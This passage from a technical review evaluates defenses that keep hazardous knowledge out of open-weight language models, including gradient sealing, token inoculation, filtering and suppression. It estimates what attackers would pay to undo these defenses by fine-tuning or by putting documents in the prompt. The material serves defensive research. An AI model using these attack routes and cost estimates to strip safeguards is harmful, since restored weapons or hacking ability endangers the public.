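The constant λ sets how much weight general ability gets. TAR addresses the right problem, but the model learns to resist only the simulated attacks, and the method failed when Qi and colleagues retested it. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparison because it took a lot of compute, was delicate and tended to make models less fluent. TAR is now mainly useful as an example of why such defenses need thorough testing. More generally, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art unlearning.

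Gradient sealing, proposed in September 2026, avoids simulating whole attacks. Each layer of a Llama or Qwen model contains gates, which compute a number u from the layer's input h and pass it through a curve φ. The curve is almost flat when u is very negative. During fine-tuning, the gradient for a gate's weights is

c · φ′(u) · h

where φ′(u) is the slope of the curve and c stands for the rest of the calculation. If the slope is close to zero, the weights barely change, whatever text the attacker uses.

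To find the gates that matter, the developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and notes where u rises most. The developer then trains the original model with ordinary unlearning and retain losses, plus a penalty of max(0, u − τ)² on those gates, where τ is a negative threshold. In a test on Qwen3.5-2B, this reduced the average slope at the selected gates by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on other text, so the seal was far from complete.

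*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* tested the method on facts about invented authors that the models had never learned. The defender used one set of facts about these authors, and the attacker trained on a different set. The table shows the highest extraction score the attacker reached while keeping at least 90% of the model's general ability. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the forbidden answers the model can complete.

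| Model | No defence | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5 | 98.4 |

Sealing helped a lot on two small models but hardly at all on the largest Qwen model. The attacker did better against the sealed 8-billion-parameter Llama than against the undefended one. Sealing contributed little even to the large success at 3 billion parameters, because NPO, an ordinary unlearning method, brought the score down to 4.4.

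A second test used Zephyr-7B, which already contained knowledge of the hazardous biology. After an attack of 125 fine-tuning steps, the sealed model answered 34.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model and 34.8% for one treated with RMU. The attack was probably too weak to distinguish the two methods, because the RMU model's accuracy barely changed, whereas such models usually recover quickly in other tests.

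Sealing needs only a small sample of text and can be applied to any finished model that has such gates. A developer who can't repeat pretraining might use it as an extra safeguard, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone.

### Marking hazardous text instead of removing it

A developer that keeps control of the weights may not need to remove the knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes Token Inoculation, which puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during continued pretraining. During fine-tuning, the model learns to give the true answer to a hazardous question when the marker comes just before it, and to refuse otherwise. The company hosting the model never inserts the marker, so users get refusals.

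On Qwen2.5-14B, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on general, biology and virology questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the marked answers cut hazardous accuracy to 1.9%, but general accuracy dropped to 47.9% because the model refused too many harmless questions. The study also found that models refused more selectively when they knew more of the hazardous material.

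This result is good for a hosted model, but the approach is wrong for an open-weight one. The training deliberately teaches the model hazardous answers, and anyone with the weights could place the marker where the training placed it. In the study's tests, typing the marker into a question didn't unlock the answers, but users couldn't control the start of the model's reply. The researchers state that they exclude attackers who have the weights from the threats they consider.

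### Labels, mistakes and timing

The methods that remain suitable for open weights make different demands on the developer.

| Method | When the developer must choose the subject | Text that needs labels | Effect of missing a hazardous document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document or token filtering | Before pretraining | Whole corpus | The model learns from it |
| Filtering with suppression | Before pretraining | Whole corpus | The model learns from it, though suppression may counteract some of this |
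| SGTM or GRAM | Before pretraining | Part of the corpus | Much of the learning goes into removable weights |
| Unlearning and distillation | Before distillation | Small forget set | Unlearning may still cover it if it resembles the forget set |
| Gradient sealing | Before release | Small sample | An attacker may use gates that the sample did not reveal |

A classifier can label a whole corpus, so the developer needs only enough good examples to train one. These are easy to get for medicine, but for a weapons topic, experts may disagree about what counts, and the examples may be too sensitive to share widely. SGTM and GRAM have the clearest advantage here because the developer can label the obvious cases and leave the doubtful ones unlabeled.

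Harmless text mislabelled as hazardous damages the model most directly under suppression. With SGTM or GRAM, the model loses only what the removable weights learned from that text. GRAM also lets the developer check the effect of deleting a module before committing to it, and keep the module if the damage is too great.

Choosing the wrong subject to remove is harder to correct with suppression than with filtering. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train filtered knowledge back into a model fairly efficiently. With suppression, the developer would face the same slow relearning that the method is meant to impose on attackers. Saving a checkpoint before suppression begins would be prudent, which is another argument for starting late.

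When the labels are good and the main worry is fine-tuning, suppression has the best evidence of adding resistance beyond what document filtering provides, while SGTM and GRAM only match filtering. But Glarou and Jaggi left comparisons of suppression with SGTM and TAR to future work. The comparison with SGTM matters more, because SGTM might do better than suppression when many hazardous documents lack labels. No one has tested suppression at a controlled rate of missing labels.

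### Combining methods

Most of these methods act at different stages, so a developer can use several together. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on their internal representations, but improved their resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all. Filtering does not prevent a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and circuit breaking made this harder for the models to do.

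Suppression with token filtering looks like the most promising untested combination. Glarou and Jaggi used suppression only with document filtering or no filter. Token filtering would hide the medical phrases that their document filter leaves behind, which would remove much of the conflict between ordinary training and suppression. The combination might also help against longer attacks, where suppression lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions.

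If ordinary training hides every medical word, the model will see those words only during suppression steps. It could then learn a shallow rule, such as predicting poorly whenever an unfamiliar medical word appears, and an attacker might undo that rule quickly. Loss masking would leave the words visible in ordinary text, but it was much easier to overcome than token removal in Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests. A useful experiment would train one suppressed model with token removal and another with loss masking, then continue the attack on each well past parity.

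## What protection an open release would get

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know how much work it would take an attacker to restore the missing knowledge. With the largest DETER model, which combined filtering with suppression, an attacker would need less than a minute on one chip to reach parity on medical articles.

### The attacker's bill

Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. The compute for an attack is therefore roughly

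C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of fine-tuning tokens. With 1.03 billion parameters and 2.09 million tokens to parity, C is about 1.3 × 10^16 operations.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* uses cost assumptions that work out at about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second on an H100, a common data-centre chip, at a rent of $4 an hour. The same assumptions give these costs for DETER's largest size:

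| Training run | Tokens | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack to parity, filtering alone | 0.10 million | 2 seconds | 0.2 cents |
| Attack to parity, filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 39 seconds | 4 cents |
| Longest attack in the study | 16 million | 5 minutes | 33 cents |
| Pretraining | 20.6 billion | 107 hours | $430 |

Suppression adds 2%, or about $9, to the cost of pretraining. That is about 200 times what the attacker pays to reach parity.

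These figures leave out the failed attempts an attacker would make while looking for a good learning rate, but twenty attempts would still cost less than a dollar. An attacker who wanted all of the missing knowledge would also have to train past parity. Even an attack a hundred times as long as the longest one would cost only about $33. Glarou and Jaggi themselves call the budgets small in absolute terms.

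The much longer attack in *Deep Ignorance* was also cheap. The protein-model study estimates that one of its full fine-tuning runs cost about $50, and concludes that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The $100 figure is probably too low, because the filtered models mostly withstood those runs. But *Deep Ignorance* similarly argues that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more.

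If even one person removes the protection, they can upload the altered model for everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### If resistance grows with the model

A model with a billion parameters would be little help to someone planning an attack on a city, but recent open-weight models are far larger. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class (Baptista, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

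The protection suppression would give at such sizes depends on how many tokens an attacker would need. The table compares two assumptions for models that use all their parameters on every token and train on 20 tokens per parameter. The attacker needs either 2.09 million tokens regardless of model size, or 0.010% of the pretraining tokens, as at DETER's largest size.

| Parameters | Cost at 2.09 million tokens | Cost at 0.010% of pretraining tokens |
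|---|---|---|
| 1.03 billion | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| 100 billion | $4 | $400 |
| 1 trillion | $40 | $40,000 |

The second assumption fits DETER's four model sizes better, but extrapolating it a thousandfold is a guess. If the assumption held, a cost of $40,000 would put off a lone amateur but not a well-funded group. The developer's 2% would come to about $8 million.

A real attack could take less compute because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion, so fine-tuning it takes about a twentieth of the compute per token that a model using all 816 billion would need. But a model that size doesn't fit on one chip, so the attacker would have to get several working together. Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. DETER increased model size and training text together, so its results don't show how much each affects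 resistance.

### Whether the text or the skill is scarce

Compute is cheap, so the difficulty of finding good training text may be a better obstacle to attackers. *Deep Ignorance* argues that this could become the main bottleneck. Its attack used 24,453 documents from WMDP, a project that collected text and test questions about hazardous knowledge. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests, and that material is a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons information. Assembling real weapons information could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, though nobody knows how good the text would need to be for an attack.

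DETER can't test this hope because PubMed is free and very large, but DETER's token counts suggest how large the collection would have to be. The WMDP documents average about 6,200 tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 340 documents of that length. If a weapons topic needed a similar amount, a patient person might gather it from published papers. Fine-tuning couldn't supply crucial steps that were secret or had never been written down, but an unfiltered model wouldn't have learned them from the web either.

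Lack of skill is a weaker barrier to fine-tuning than it used to be. Meta's announcement recommends a ready-made tool for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, which helps both honest developers and attackers. AI models can also do more of the work. According to the announcement on the website of Kimi, Moonshot's family of models, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking, including training and evaluation software. It then analysed experimental results and improved the walking controller until the simulated person could walk for 11.2 seconds. A model that can do this can probably also help someone with fine-tuning decisions, such as choosing a learning rate.

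### What recovery costs in protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering in a field where the data is already public. A protein language model learns from strings of amino acids by predicting hidden ones. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, using about 315 billion tokens at every size. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size.

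The table shows the cost of recovery for one group of proteins, from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses.

| Parameters | Operations, in units of 10^18 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

Recovery took far more effort than in DETER, even though filtering was these models' only protection. The tests are too different for us to explain the gap, but it is another sign that parity on PubMed is easy to reach.

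Restoring the removed knowledge takes more compute in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model may not have needed more data than the 650-million-parameter one. It uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, so if both needed the same number of tokens, restoring the largest would take 17 to 19 × 10^18 operations, which is within the measured range.

The model relearned the more worrying proteins sooner. At 650 million parameters, recovery on a group of dangerous pathogens cost about $4 to $6 of training, and the model had already caught up on influenza A at the first check, after at most $2. An average over a whole field can therefore make the most hazardous part look better protected than it is.

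Some ability also returned without any forbidden data. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and suggest controlling access to the models or the data. They think controlling data is promising because the models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well. The study didn't test suppression, which might raise these costs, but twenty times $79 is still less than $1,600.

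### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model, because filtering removes facts about a subject but not the general ability to read. A capable model can still use information from a paper in its prompt or one it finds with a search tool.

*Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Claude was told to make each question hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one who had the abstract. The models answered once without the abstract and once with it, and the filtered models did well when they had it.

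Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when an abstract in the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever it appears. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts, none of the defences worked. Fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

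An attacker could paste documents into the prompt instead of training the model on them. Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3.1 Pro both accept a million tokens at once, enough for about 160 documents of the length in the WMDP collection. A million tokens is about half the training text needed to bring DETER's largest suppressed model to parity, and ten times what the filtered model needed.

The test was easy because it gave the model the one abstract that contained the answer. A real project would require finding many sources, noticing which were wrong and combining the rest. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their own field better than non-experts do, and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models. If ignorance makes a model a poor researcher, suppression could still help against an attacker with a search tool. A good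 experiment would give suppressed, filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and a long task, then compare the results.

### Whether ignorance is worth building

Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining and filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned that filtering alone is insufficient for open weights, because attackers can still fine-tune the model or put the missing knowledge in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* played down the danger from search tools in a footnote, on the grounds that a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks he based that argument too much on the chatbots of 2025. He can write code himself, but AI agents that run his experiments help him a great deal. Someone who could find a dangerous paper alone might likewise benefit from an agent that reads it, plans the work and fixes mistakes.

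Some critics doubt that removing hazardous knowledge from a model is worthwhile. Even if filtering removed all of it and fine-tuning could never restore it, the model could still look it up. To prevent misuse, the developer would need to train the model to refuse to help, or run a monitor that stops it. But a reliable refusal or monitor would also stop a model that had known the material from the start, so the filtering would be unnecessary.

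This is a good argument about a hosted model if its other safeguards are reliable. They usually aren't completely reliable, so keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model can still help as a second layer. *Deep Ignorance* also notes the practical benefit that a company could store that knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

Casper and colleagues note that users of open-weight models can disable the refusals and monitoring that a host would rely on. The model's lack of hazardous knowledge is one of the few protections that remain after download. It is worth having if it does little harm, but it isn't sufficient. It would probably protect against people who ask a dangerous question on impulse and give up when the answer is useless. A determined group could fine-tune the model, give it the missing text, or wait for someone else to publish a restored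 version.

### From medicine to weapons and hacking

Hazardous biology is the closest match to DETER's medical test, since both depend on many specific facts. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and fails on tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Suppression may have the same limits. Even for biology, filtering has a mixed record. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation that found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss.

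Ordinary chemistry is so useful for working out hazardous chemistry that a sufficiently capable model might reconstruct some of the chemical weapons knowledge the filter removed. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless training data, and DETER's models are too small to answer it.

Cybersecurity is probably the worst match for this approach. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and debugging one, so a model can get better at hacking just by getting better at code. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro supports this. Baptista reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version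 without these measures. It failed twice as often, but still did better than its predecessor.

Suppression might lower that score further, but a forget set of exploit code would also contain a lot of ordinary programming, so the suppression steps would tend to weaken a skill the developer badly wants to keep. The ordinary training that repairs such damage could also bring back the hacking ability, because hacking and programming overlap so much.

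### What developers report

Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By this standard, a release is acceptable if attackers can already get equally capable help elsewhere. Suppressing hazardous knowledge in one developer's models therefore has limited effect, since an attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

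K3.1 Pro's result is harder to interpret because the model is, according to Kimi, a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. If K3's pretraining text still contained the cyber material, removing that material from later training would leave the knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning might revive it quickly.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because of the particular risks of open weights, and says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. The announcement does not mention data filtering. Earlier experiments give little reason to expect safeguards added after pretraining to survive a serious attempt to remove them.

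Neither Meta's announcement nor Baptista's account of Moonshot's measures mentions suppression during pretraining. Both appeared in October 2026, a month before the DETER paper. Filtering has been in use for longer, but *Deep Ignorance* found that the frontier developers who mentioned it did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

Tests of altered models are also rare. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. These tests matter most for the decision to publish. A developer could fine-tune the suppressed model on the best hazardous text available, give it search tools and measure how much it helps with a dangerous task. If that version would be too dangerous to publish, the original isn't safe to release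 either, because the attacks measured so far take too few resources.
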